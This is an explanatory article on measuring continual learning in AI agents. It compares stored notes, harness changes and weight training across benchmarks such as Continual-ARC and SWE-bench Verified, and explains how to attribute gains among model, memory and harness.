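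The benchmark uses 25 of these puzzles, which it calls tasks, and presents each one eight times, for a stream of 200 instances. Up to four tasks are active at once. A task typically appears about three times and is then set aside while others take its place. The median gap before a task returns is five instances, and the longest is 141. New tasks keep appearing until about halfway through the stream.

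For each instance, the agent sees a label for the task and an input grid, but no rule and no examples. It can submit an output grid, and it finds out only whether the grid is right. It can also request a demonstration, which is another input with its correct output. Each wrong answer and each demonstration uses one unit of the agent's budget, with a limit of eight of each. Failing an instance counts as using all 16 units, however few demonstrations the agent requested. An agent that requests two demonstrations and gives one wrong answer before the right one has used 3 units, or 18.75% of its budget. If it had kept the rule from an earlier visit, it could have solved the instance without using any units.

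The label makes the test easier than most real work, where an agent isn't told that it has solved the same problem before. Lenton and colleagues include the label because the same input can be valid for two different rules, and because they regard recognizing a task and remembering how to solve it as separate abilities. They change the labels for each run, which makes it harder to look up published solutions by label.

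Each instance starts in a new conversation. After the final verdict, the agent gets another turn to save whatever it likes, so it knows whether its answer was right when it decides what to keep.

At the end of the stream, the testers freeze the agent and give it two tests of 100 instances each. The *seen test* has four new instances of each of the 25 tasks. The *held-out test* has 100 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set that never appeared in the stream. The agent starts every instance from the same frozen state, so it can't use what it discovers on one to solve another. Lenton and colleagues call success on the seen test memorization and success on the held-out test generalization, although the seen test also requires more than a saved answer.

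### Measuring the saving

Each system has its own reset control, which plays the same instances. For the stream, Lenton and colleagues calculate the share learned:

$$L = \frac{\text{reset spend} - \text{learner spend}}{\text{reset spend} - \text{perfect-memory spend}}.$$

Perfect memory is a hypothetical version of the same system that pays the reset control's price on the first visit to each task and nothing after that. Suppose each task appears five times and the reset control spends 60% of its budget on every visit. Perfect memory would spend 60% on one visit in five, or 12% on average. If the learner spends 36% on average, then

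$$L = \frac{60 - 36}{60 - 12} = \frac{24}{48} = 0.5,$$

so it made half of the possible saving. An agent that keeps nothing should score about 0, and an agent whose notes mislead it can score below 0. The normalized gain in Continual Learning Bench instead counts the whole distance to a perfect score as headroom, including first visits, on which memory of the task can't help.

On the frozen tests, the lowest conceivable spend is zero, so the saving is simply a share of what the reset control spends:

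$$S = \frac{\text{reset spend} - \text{learner spend}}{\text{reset spend}}.$$

Qwen3.5-9B with trained weights, for example, used 36.0% of its budget on the seen test, while its reset control used 84.0%, a saving of 0.57. On the held-out test it used 60.4% and the control used 84.7%, a saving of 0.29. Because $S$ is relative, a fall from 2% to 1% gives the same $S$ as a fall from 80% to 40%, so the underlying percentages matter too.

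### Saving the examples instead of the answer

Fresh instances rule out saved answers but not every kind of cache. Lenton and colleagues ran a baseline that stores the demonstrations a model has bought and shows them again for free when the task returns. The model still has to work out the rule from the demonstrations each time. This baseline saved 0.37 on the seen test with Qwen3.5-9B and 0.44 with GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger open model, because it didn't pay for the same demonstrations twice. On held-out tasks it had nothing to replay, so it saved nothing.

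An agent can therefore do better on fresh instances without having stored a rule. To show that its own notes help more than old examples would, it has to outperform an agent given only the examples. For the database agent, those examples would be a folder of raw query results from earlier sessions, which the harness loads without any conclusions drawn from them.

A second baseline, the program library, also stores the rule. The model writes a Python program for each task, and the library keeps the program if it reproduces all the demonstrations. When the task returns, the library runs the program first and prompts the model to repair it only if the answer is wrong. This saved 0.65 with Qwen and 0.81 with GLM on the seen test.

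### What the harnesses saved

The experiments mainly use prime-agent, a general harness that lets the agent run code and save notes, programs and skills. The table gives the savings on both tests, with 95% intervals in parentheses. "Guidance" means instructions to write a program for each task, check it against the demonstrations, save it and run it first when the task returns. In the rows with guidance, the reset controls received the same instructions, so the savings come from what the agent kept.

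| System | Qwen3.5-9B: seen | Qwen3.5-9B: held-out | GLM-5.3 Flash: seen | GLM-5.3 Flash: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached demonstrations | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.57) | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| Program library | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.86) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.00) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.14) |
| Harness as shipped | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |
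| Harness with guidance | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) |
| Harness with guidance and GLM's notes | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.42) | −0.05 (−0.10 to 0.00) | – | – |
| Harness with trained weights | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) | – | – |

As shipped, the harness did worse than cached demonstrations with both models. Two more runs with GLM saved 0.29 and 0.37 on the seen test, and the saving across all three runs was 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33). After many more plays of the held-out test, GLM also showed a small saving there of 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12). So the harness helped GLM a little, but a single run was too noisy to show it.

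GLM had written down a rule for every one of the 25 tasks, but the harness often didn't show it the relevant one. The harness showed at most six saved entries at the start of an instance and chose them before the task was known. GLM returned 154 times to a task that already had an entry, and that entry was shown on only 40 of these returns. On those 40, GLM solved every instance and spent 10.6% of its budget. On the other 114 it spent 23.7%, about the same as the reset control's 24.7% on returns. The entries weren't assigned at random, so the tasks in those 40 returns may have been somewhat easier, but the size of the difference suggests that the rules were useful when GLM saw them.

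Lenton and colleagues also tested prime-agent, hermes-agent and OpenClaw with GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model. As shipped, none of the three saved a measurable amount. They failed for different reasons. Prime-agent discards an entry at the end of the session unless the model marks it as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did so in 600 sessions. Hermes-agent loaded its skill files on almost every return, but they mostly contained general advice. OpenClaw copies a memory into its permanent file only after the agent has searched for it repeatedly with different queries, which the agent never did.

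Asking the agents to store anything that might help with future instances was enough for one harness, prime-agent, which had a saving of 0.42 on the seen test with GPT-6 Luna at high reasoning effort. OpenClaw wrote 84 notes in its stream but read a note named for the current task on one of the 131 returns in its log, and its saving was within the range of chance. The full guidance told the agents what to store and where to look for it, and raised the savings of all three harnesses to between 0.62 and 0.72. So the harnesses could support this kind of learning, but their own instructions didn't lead the model to do it.

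None of this clearly carried over to new puzzles. GLM's saving of 0.07 with guidance on held-out tasks could easily be chance, and three runs together gave a saving of 0.01. A checked program for one puzzle solves new inputs to that puzzle, but not other puzzles, because they have different rules.

### The same teacher for notes and weights

Lenton and colleagues compared teaching Qwen through notes with teaching it through weight updates, using GLM as the teacher in both cases. For the notes, GLM played the whole stream and wrote the files, and Qwen then worked from them. For the weight updates, they used a method called DAgger. Qwen played in the harness, and GLM supplied the reply it would have given in each situation Qwen reached. Training then adjusted an adapter to make Qwen's replies more like GLM's. The training therefore covered situations that Qwen's mistakes led to, which GLM might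 never reach in its own games.

GLM's notes saved Qwen a measurable amount only when both models had the guidance, and even then Qwen often failed to benefit from them. In the last 50 instances of the stream, Qwen opened the program for the right task 30 times. The program would have given the correct output in 27 of those instances, but Qwen solved only 17 of the 30.

In a further test, Lenton and colleagues put all 71 of GLM's note files, about 89,000 tokens, into every request. Qwen saved 0.64 on the seen test, about as much as with trained weights, but only 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) on the held-out test, so poor access to the notes can't explain the earlier held-out results. They also had GLM write Qwen a letter with whatever would help most on future tasks, including unfamiliar ones, but it didn't help on held-out tasks either.

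DAgger saved 0.29 on the same held-out test, and more varied experience increased the saving. In a version of the benchmark where one system serves several users with different puzzles, Qwen saved 0.40 after training on 50 tasks and 0.39 after training on 100. Retraining it from scratch on all the examples from those 100 tasks raised the saving to 0.46.

The two routes didn't use equal amounts of teaching material, however. The single-user adapter was trained on 21,047 of GLM's replies, including its reasoning. These came to 21.3 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as GLM's files. The training took 263 hours of GPU time, at an estimated cost of $1,182. The experiment shows that this training taught Qwen something that GLM's files and letter did not, but not how the two routes would compare with equal material or equal cost.

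### Learning the puzzles or learning the harness

Part of what Qwen learned was how to work inside its harness, which has little to do with solving puzzles. Before training, it solved only 18 of the 100 held-out tasks in the prime-agent harness, compared with 31 in a plain loop with no tools or memory. It often wrote replies that contained no readable action, which eventually led the harness to end 48% to 68% of the stream's instances, depending on the harness version. GLM, by contrast, did better in the harness. With its memory wiped, it used about 23% of its held-out budget there, compared with about 41% in the plain loop.

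Qwen's reset control was therefore handicapped, which made the saving from training look larger. Untrained Qwen spent about 73% of its held-out budget in the plain loop and the trained model spent 60.4%, so the saving against the plain loop is about 0.17 instead of 0.29. But the trained model solved 47 to 52 of the held-out tasks on each play, compared with 31 for untrained Qwen in the plain loop, so it learned more than how to operate the harness.

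Another control shows that a page of playing rules can account for some of the improvement. GLM had read this page during training, but Qwen never saw it. When Lenton and colleagues gave the page to the untrained Qwen, it saved 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) on held-out tasks without any experience. The page also reduced the share of instances on which the untrained Qwen answered before seeing any demonstration from 35% to 5%. Text in the context can therefore help with unfamiliar tasks if it describes a generally useful way of working. Training saved a further 0.19 (0.13 to 0.26) beyond the page.

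### Limits of the puzzle results

Most of these results come from small or inexpensive models. Kimi K3.1 Pro showed the same pattern on harder puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, with a saving of 0.66 on seen tasks under guidance and none on held-out ones. On ARC-AGI-3 games, the harness solved 65.8% of the stream's levels, while the model alone solved 25.8%. But the harness solved the same number with its memory wiped, so its advantage came from how it played, not from its memory. Frontier models might choose better notes, but Lenton and colleagues leave that question open.

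The held-out test also leaves little room for notes to reduce the number of units a strong model uses. An agent must see at least one example to know a new puzzle's rule. With guidance and no memory, GLM used an average of 2.60 units on a held-out instance, including 1.86 on demonstrations. Notes that prevented every wrong answer and failure would have reduced the total by at most 28%, unless they also helped GLM find the rule from fewer examples.

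Shared building blocks might have done that, since the Re-ARC rules are all built from one library of 160 simple functions. Lenton and colleagues told GLM to collect such functions, but it mostly saved a complete solution for each task. When they instead gave it 131 of the library's functions, it used them in fewer than a tenth of instances and saved nothing. This suggests GLM made poor use of general tools, but another model might do better with the same library.

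Grid puzzles suit the guidance unusually well because a program can be checked exactly against the examples. Sales forecasts and an editor's taste have no comparable check. The weight training needed a stronger teacher model whose reasoning was available, and two attempts to train Qwen with less help from the teacher failed. Rewarding Qwen for the games it won stalled because it won too few, and a form of self-distillation made it play worse than before.

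The experiments also had two practical flaws. Prime-agent's bundled Python skills failed to load in the ARC-AGI-1 runs, although replays with the skills installed showed no difference beyond chance. The search for the best training settings used 23 of the held-out tasks. Excluding those tasks lowers the saving from DAgger from 0.29 to 0.27.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares notes and weight updates on tasks that look more like office work. It tests eight methods, mainly on Qwen3-8B, and takes each through a series of stages. GEPA and ACE change only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a playbook. Four other methods train the weights, and the last two compress information into small trained components or temporary weight changes.

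The paper measures the benefit to tasks the system hasn't reached yet as forward transfer:

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{(a_2 - b_2) + (a_3 - b_3) + \dots + (a_K - b_K)}{K-1}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of stages, $a_k$ is the accuracy on stage $k$ just before the system trains on it, and $b_k$ is the original model's accuracy on that stage. If training on stage 1 raises accuracy on stage 2 from 40% to 45%, and training on both raises accuracy on stage 3 from 30% to 33%, forward transfer is 4 points. Forward transfer, like the held-out saving in Continual-ARC, counts only tasks that are still new to the system.

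The results depend on what changes between the stages.

| What changes | Test | Text methods | Weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field | Tool use, then financial questions, then biology | GEPA gained almost 40 points on finance and lost nearly all of it after biology | SDFT, which keeps the model close to its earlier outputs, finished at or above its starting level on all three |
| Particular facts | Monthly revisions of Wikipedia | Learned the most changed facts, but did worse on unchanged ones | GRPO, which reinforces the better of several attempts, learned some changes without this harm |
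| A trend over time | Predicting share prices from company filings, year by year | Did worse on future years | SDFT reached about 62% on future years, but GRPO got worse |
| The agent's surroundings | Chains of steps in web applications | ACE raised success on three-step Gmail chains from 32.4% to 46.5% | Imitating a stronger model raised it from 0% to 40.0% |

Several of these results are weaker than they look. In the original Wikipedia test, SDFT also did much worse on unchanged facts. The paper's appendix repeats the test without the formatting-only changes and with partial credit. In that version, SDFT no longer did worse on unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed facts either. The share-price test has 50 validation filings per year, and random guessing would get at least 62% of them right about 6% of the time. Few future years remain near the end of the sequence.

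The web results don't clearly separate memory from skill. ACE built its playbook from 25 to 30 chains with no held-out test, so its gain may come partly from having seen the same chains before. The two web methods also used different models, Qwen-32B for the playbook and Qwen-8B for weight training, so the results don't show which method works better.

Even so, the paper's main results match Continual-ARC's. Saved text can quickly improve performance on tasks the agent has already seen, but it carried over poorly to new puzzles in Continual-ARC and to future years in the other paper. Some kinds of weight training carried over better. The training method also mattered a lot in both studies, since learning from rewards failed when successes were rare or the rewards were noisy. Neither study supports a general rule that weight updates produce skill and notes produce only memory.

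### How different a held-out task is

Other studies have found that notes clearly help agents on tasks the studies describe as held-out. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) let agents write memories during 100 tasks and then froze the memories for 50 others. Agents with memory solved 47 to 49 of the 50, while agents without it solved 39. In *MIRIX-2.0* (2026), memories from about 40 training tasks raised success by 7.0 points on new household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and by 7.5 points on new shopping tasks. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* reports that memories built from failures on 16 tasks raised success by 9 to 17 points on 86 others.

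These results are consistent with Continual-ARC, because the new tasks were much closer to the old ones. The 50 tasks in the first study came from the same distribution as the 100 before them. ALFWorld has only six types of task, so a procedure for heating one object may work for another. By the definitions used here, many of these new tasks would be fresh instances. The failures that Recuris recorded helped only where the same kinds of failure still occurred on the new tasks. On an airline task where few such failures remained, the memory had little to improve.

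In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) report that an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model reached 94.1% success on ALFWorld's official held-out tasks, compared with 89.6% for a hand-written expert program. They concluded that these tasks were too similar to the training tasks to test generalization, so they trained on the easier groups of tasks and tested on the harder ones. For example, an agent trained to clean objects might be tested on heating one.

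Training alone often failed to carry over to these new groups, but an adapter trained to use retrieved past attempts did substantially better. This makes the weight-training result in Continual-ARC look less general. The results may differ because Ferraz and colleagues trained on successful expert attempts, while DAgger also trained Qwen to recover from its own mistakes. But the combined system had an advantage. The researchers assumed that someone could collect a few example attempts for each new group, so its memory held examples from groups that the weights had not been trained on.

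Experience can also make an agent worse at tasks it hasn't seen. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, kept the weights of Gemini 3.6 Flash fixed and let three methods revise its memory, prompt or harness over a series of different tasks. They tested each version on separate examples from every group of tasks, including groups the agent hadn't reached. By the end, average accuracy had risen by 1.4 to 3.7 points, depending on the method. But after one of the methods, GEPA, revised the prompt for science experiments in a text simulation, the agent's accuracy on tool-use requests it had not yet practised fell by 5.5 points. Testing the agent only on new examples of the science tasks would not have revealed this drop.

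## Finding which part made the agent better

Suppose a company's database agent has been in service for a year and now has a newer model, a revised harness and a long file of notes. It answers far more new questions correctly than it did at first. The company may be paying for all three changes and wants to know which ones helped. It could change one part at a time and compare the scores, but this gives a clear answer only if the parts work independently, and in agents they often don't.

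### One change at a time, then in combination

The first example covers only the model and the memory. A tester runs four versions of the agent on the same questions, with these invented scores out of 100.

| | Without memory | With memory | Memory adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| New model | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| New model adds | 20 | 33 | |

The two changes together are worth 35 points. Memory adds 2 points to the old model and 15 to the new one, so it has no single contribution. The same is true of the model, which adds 20 points without memory and 33 with it. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and its size is the difference between the two effects of memory:

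$$(75 - 60) - (42 - 40) = 13.$$

These 13 points appear only when the agent has both the new model and the memory. Testing each change separately on the old agent would give a total of 2 + 20 = 22 points, which misses the 13. Removing each part separately from the new agent would give 15 + 33 = 48 points, because the 13 are counted twice.

One way to get shares that add up to the total gain is to average each part's gain over the two possible orders of making the changes. Memory's share is (2 + 15)/2 = 8.5 points, and the model's is (20 + 33)/2 = 26.5. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, splits the interaction equally between the two parts by convention, not because the test showed that they contributed equally to it.

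The average also doesn't show how much memory adds to each model, which is what a buyer most needs to know. No version of this agent gains 8.5 points from memory. If the four scores had been 40, 55, 73 and 75, memory would have added 15 points to the old model and 2 to the new one, but the shares would still be 8.5 and 26.5. A company keeping its old model should buy the memory if it sees these scores, but probably not if it sees the original ones.

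A revised harness doubles the number of versions to eight.

| Model | Memory | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | 40 | 44 |
| Old | Yes | 42 | 52 |
| New | No | 60 | 62 |
| New | Yes | 75 | 85 |

The agent now gains 45 points in total. Made alone to the original agent, the model change adds 20 points, the harness change 4 and the memory change 2, which is only 26 together. Averaging each change's gain over the six possible orders of making the changes gives the model 26.2 points, memory 12.2 and the harness 6.7. But if the company only wants to know whether to keep the memory in its current agent, it needs two of the eight scores, 85 with memory and 62 without it.

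Interactions are also harder to measure than shares. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error is 3 points for memory's averaged share in the first table, 4.2 for its effect on one model, and 6 for the interaction. An interaction of 13 points would then be only about twice its standard error. Repeated runs are therefore most necessary for measuring the interaction, which shows whether the parts depend on one another.

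### Writing notes and using them

If each model wrote its own notes, the 15 points that memory adds to the new model's score could come from better notes or from better use of them. To find out, the tester can give each model a frozen copy of the other's notes. Suppose the new model scores 64 with the old model's notes. Those notes then add 4 points to its score, and switching to its own notes adds another 11.

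In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this division on a larger scale. One model, the agent, works through a series of tasks. A second model, the *evolver*, reads the records of these attempts and revises the files in the agent's harness. All weights stay fixed. On SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) and SkillsBench (86 tasks from various fields), the evolver can edit only skill files. On MCP-Atlas (500 requests that require several tools), it can also edit prompts and memories. The agent gets its score for a task before the evolver sees the attempt, so feedback from a task cannot affect the score for that task.

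Lin and colleagues measured how well seven evolvers write useful updates. They paired each evolver with three agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, and averaged the gains. Stronger models were not reliably better evolvers. The evolvers' average gains ranged from 5.9 to 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.6 to 3.6 on MCP-Atlas and from 0.7 to 3.8 on SkillsBench. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, came first on SkillsBench, ahead of Opus 4.6. On one SkillsBench task, counting jobs in a stream of events, both models wrote a skill with the same five steps, and either version raised the Opus agent's score from 0.67 to 1.

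To measure how well an agent can benefit from updates, they paired six agents with three evolvers and took each agent's largest gain. The table shows these gains in percentage points, with each agent's starting score in parentheses.

| Agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 (from 3.6%) | 1.0 (from 3.6%) | 5.8 (from 0.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.3 (from 20.7%) | 4.3 (from 25.0%) | 1.1 (from 4.7%) |
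| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 (from 26.2%) | 7.0 (from 28.0%) | 7.0 (from 0.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 (from 66.0%) | 3.6 (from 42.4%) | 15.1 (from 5.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 (from 73.2%) | 3.2 (from 54.0%) | 3.5 (from 24.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 (from 74.2%) | 3.6 (from 61.0%) | 5.8 (from 25.6%) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of medium strength benefit most. Strong models already solve many of the tasks, and weak ones fail to use the help. The pattern is clear on SWE-bench Verified if we divide each model's gain by its room for improvement. Qwen3-32B achieved about 5% of its possible gain, Qwen3-235B 24% and Opus 4.6 10%. The pattern is much less regular on SkillsBench, where each task is worth 1.2 points, so Qwen3-235B's gain is a single extra task.

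Taking the largest of three gains also makes small benefits look more reliable than they are. Haiku 4.5 started at 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified and scored 65.0%, 68.4% and 65.4% with the three evolvers. Its score fell slightly with two of them and rose by an average of 0.3 points across all three, but the table lists its gain as 2.4 points.

The averages for the evolvers can hide large differences between agents. With Opus 4.6 as evolver on SWE-bench Verified, the three agents gained 2.2, 2.8 and 17.3 points, so the average of 7.4 is not close to any agent's gain. On SkillsBench, the best and worst evolvers differ by eight passes out of 258. This difference is too small to rank the evolvers, but it supports the view that they differ little.

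Lin and colleagues advise developers to spend money on the model that does the tasks rather than the one that writes the updates (the evolver). Qwen3-235B reached 40.0% on SWE-bench Verified with its best evolver, while Opus 4.6 reached 75.2% with its worst. This is good advice for choosing between these models, but the results don't show how much a weak agent would gain from good notes based on another agent's experience, because each evolver worked from the agent's own attempts. An agent that rarely succeeds gives its evolver few successes to learn from.

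Weak agents also made poor use of skills. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When it loaded one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. A language model made these judgments without seeing the agents' names. In one case, Qwen3-32B chose the right skill but requested it in a format that the harness rejected. In another, it loaded instructions for turning an essay into an audiobook, ran into a missing file, and never tried the alternatives that the skill listed.

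In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same human-written skills to remove the difference in experience. On 103 tasks they selected, the skills raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 31.1 points but lowered that of Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, by 8.8. The selection exaggerates this contrast because they kept only tasks where skills helped stronger models clearly more than weak ones. Across all 607 tasks, every model gained a little, and the gains had no clear relation to model strength. The 103 tasks are still useful for finding out why the same text can help one model and not another. In 86% of the weak models' failures, the agent broke a requirement stated in the skill.

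Writing ability mattered more in these experiments than in those of Lin and colleagues. The three weakest models' average score fell from 0.294 to 0.271 when each rewrote its own skills without seeing any attempts, but rose to 0.387 when the much stronger Kimi-K3 rewrote the skills for them. Kimi-K3 and the weak models were given the same page of advice on how weak models tend to fail. When Kimi-K3 was given a single sentence of instruction instead, the gain from its rewritten skills was 5.1 to 6.0 points smaller, depending on the model. A small model may therefore be able to write down what went wrong in an attempt it has just read, but be much worse at predicting what another attempt will need.

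### Memory across generations of Claude

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) compares memory across several generations of Claude models, and its experiments include the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Anthropic was testing its own product, since the models ran in Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service. Each question began in a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. After each question, the agent was told the correct answer and then wrote its notes.

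*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, lists average rewards from Anthropic's chart. Opus 5.5 scored 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.644 and 0.833. The older Opus 5 scored lower without memory, at 0.564, but reached about 0.82 with it.

Memory therefore raised the reward by about 0.26 with Opus 5 but only 0.18 with Opus 5.5. Upgrading from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 added 0.09 for an agent without memory and less than 0.02 for an agent with it. This interaction has the opposite sign to the one in the invented example, where the new model gained more from memory. Here the two improvements partly substitute for each other, probably because both reduce the number of exploratory queries. By the benchmark's formula, a reward of 0.838 corresponds to about 2.4 queries per question if every answer is correct, and an agent can rarely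 answer a question with fewer than one.

The notes also differed from model to model. According to a Chinese account of the experiments, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of guesses that it had never checked. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had confirmed. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, proposing an explanation, testing it and writing down a rule with the reason for trusting it. Without a reminder, Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering nine times out of ten, while Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time.

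Some of Sonnet 4.6's weakness was easy to fix without changing the model. One added instruction to read the notes first and explicitly test its hypotheses nearly doubled its score. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 only needed to be told that a memory folder existed. Telling these two models to record only failures removed most of the benefit of memory.

Anthropic concludes that developers should tell a strong model what memory is for and let it decide what to save. The result for the failures-only rule supports this, but it doesn't show that instructions help old models and hurt new ones. The helpful instruction was about reading and checking, while the harmful one restricted what the model could write. The restriction might also have hurt Sonnet 4.6, and the instruction about reading and checking might not have hurt Opus 5. A tester would have to give both instructions to both models to separate the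 effect of the instruction from that of the model.

### Four hundred files and one badge

One of Anthropic's comparisons uses the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which a player earns badges by defeating opponents. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had won one badge and written 413 files in 225 folders. At the same point, Claude Fable 5 had four badges and ten files, with nine in two folders and an overview at the top level.

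Sonnet 3.7 made a file for each battle, item and character it came across, and many soon went out of date. Around step 10,000, it started its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no moves in the game. Fable 5 saved plans, routes and rules it had tested, and left out anything it could see on the screen, such as its money and position. For example, after failing seven times to catch an easy Pokémon, it noted that changing the timing of its button presses had worked at once.

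Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, concludes that agents should store what is hard to rediscover. This is sensible, and Sonnet 3.7's 17 wasted steps show how a large collection of notes can hinder an agent. But the badge counts don't show how much the better notes helped. Fable 5 is several generations newer and might have won four badges with no notes, or with Sonnet 3.7's. Of the four scores in the two-by-two table, the comparison gives only the two with memory.

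The missing runs would be expensive to carry out. A tester could stop both games at the same point and let each model continue in separate runs with its own folder, the other model's folder and an empty one. If Fable 5 did as well with Sonnet 3.7's 413 files as with its own, its tidier notes would not explain its lead.

### Revising notes between sessions

An agent has to decide what to save before it knows what it will need. In a later stage that Anthropic calls *dreaming*, a model reviews notes and session records while the agent is idle, correcting mistakes and reorganizing what it finds. Anthropic tested this on a wrong note from the Pokémon game.

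To get past Mount Moon, the player enters a cave on its west side and leaves on the east. Claude used a building near the entrance as a landmark, but its notes wrongly placed the building on the east side, so when Claude left the building it believed it had already crossed the mountain. In one continuation of the game, Claude kept the wrong note, dropped down a one-way ledge back to the earlier road three times, and never reached the next city. In the other, a dreaming session first compared the notes with the session records and corrected the location. Claude then went straight back to the mountain and got through.

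This comes much closer to a clean swap than the contest between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5, because the model and the game were the same and only the notes differed. It is convincing evidence that a single false note can stop an agent and that dreaming can fix the problem. But there was only one run of each kind, built around an error Anthropic already knew about, so the comparison doesn't provide an estimate of how often dreaming helps.

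Dreaming also uses extra computation and the original records. An agent that could search those records during play might find the mistake itself. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, argues for this simpler approach and reports that dreaming gave strong models no gain over searching their own logs. Kumar wrote for the company Hatchery about a memory system that the company had tested itself, so both sides have a commercial interest in their claims.

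Anthropic's tests with search suggest the answer depends on the task. Anthropic had Opus 5 build a wiki (a set of linked pages) from about 350,000 internal files of Stainless, a software company it had bought. It then scored answers to 25 questions by the share of grading criteria they met.

| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 dreaming sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 dreaming sessions | 48% |
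| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the best wiki | 61% |

The wiki added only 8 points for an agent that already had search, so the first two rows alone could make it look like a larger part of the agent's ability than it is. Search and the wiki overlap, since the agent can find many answers with either. Combining them also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, which a buyer would have to weigh against the cost of building the wiki over 128 sessions.

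The wiki did better than search alone on questions that required combining documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, over half of which needed several files, agents scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where one file usually held the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third case, Claude turned ten documents into 68 pages that took up 1.77 times as much space as the originals. These experiments are mostly about organizing supplied documents, so they are weaker evidence about learning from the agent's own experience than the Pokémon game is.

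### The same model in different frameworks

The reverse experiment keeps the model fixed and changes the software. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compared nine frameworks, software packages for building systems of cooperating agents. With the same model and task, the best memory design scored 23.8% and the worst 6.1%. Changing which agents could communicate reduced success in large groups from above 90% to below 30%. The slowest way of organizing the work took 62 times as long as calling the model directly.

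Differences of this size can come from details that have little to do with a framework's central idea. Orogat and colleagues wrote a minimal version of the slowest design and found that most of the delay came from how its developers had implemented it. They also found that planning features changed accuracy by anything from a 15.7-point gain to a 32.3-point loss, compared with an agent without a plan. The large losses came from plans in the wrong format, not from bad reasoning, but a tester who saw only the final score could easily have blamed the model.

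The effect of even one sentence in a prompt can depend on the model. In a travel-planning example, GPT-4o-mini never used the search tool when its instructions called the tool optional, but did use it when they told it to get prices there. Claude Opus 5 used the tool with either wording.

Orogat and colleagues go too far when they conclude that architecture is the main influence on how these systems behave. They compared ten models in the planning tests but held the model fixed in all the others. Those other tests can show that the software matters, but not whether it matters more than the model. Lin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, though their evolvers could edit only a small part of the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of evolver changed an agent's score by at most 5 points, while Opus 4.6 started 53.5 points above Qwen3-235B.

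A more extensive revision of the harness can raise scores much more. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a procedure that edits the harness automatically and keeps only changes that pass its checks. The procedure raised the score of the model GLM-5 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, from 44.4% to 85.0%, with the model, tools and budget unchanged. Scores improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but by very different amounts. Whether the model or the harness "matters more" therefore depends on how much the models and harnesses being compared differ.

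### What a swap cannot settle

A low score after a swap can mean that the new part is bad or that it doesn't fit the rest. These explanations are especially hard to tell apart for stored state, because a particular model wrote it, usually for itself. In Continual-ARC, Qwen benefited from GLM's notes only when both models had the same guidance about how to write and use them. If the database agent's old model gains nothing from the new model's notes, the notes may be useless, or they may rely on abbreviations that only the new model can interpret.

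A tester can narrow this down by giving the same notes to a third model, or by having someone reword them without adding facts. If the old model then improves, the wording was at least part of the problem. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that wording matters, since Gemma-4-E4B rose from 0.029 to 0.170 with Kimi-K3's versions of the skills. But those versions could also include extra checks and supporting material, so better wording may not explain the whole improvement.

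The fit between a model and its harness is harder to test. *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out that a harness written as code contains assumptions about how a model should act, which become outdated as models change. In the eight-version table, the new model might score badly in the old harness only because that harness was built around the old model's weaknesses. The tester would then credit the new harness for removing a handicap. The tester could adjust the harness for each model with an equal budget, but then "old harness" would no longer mean the same software in every row.

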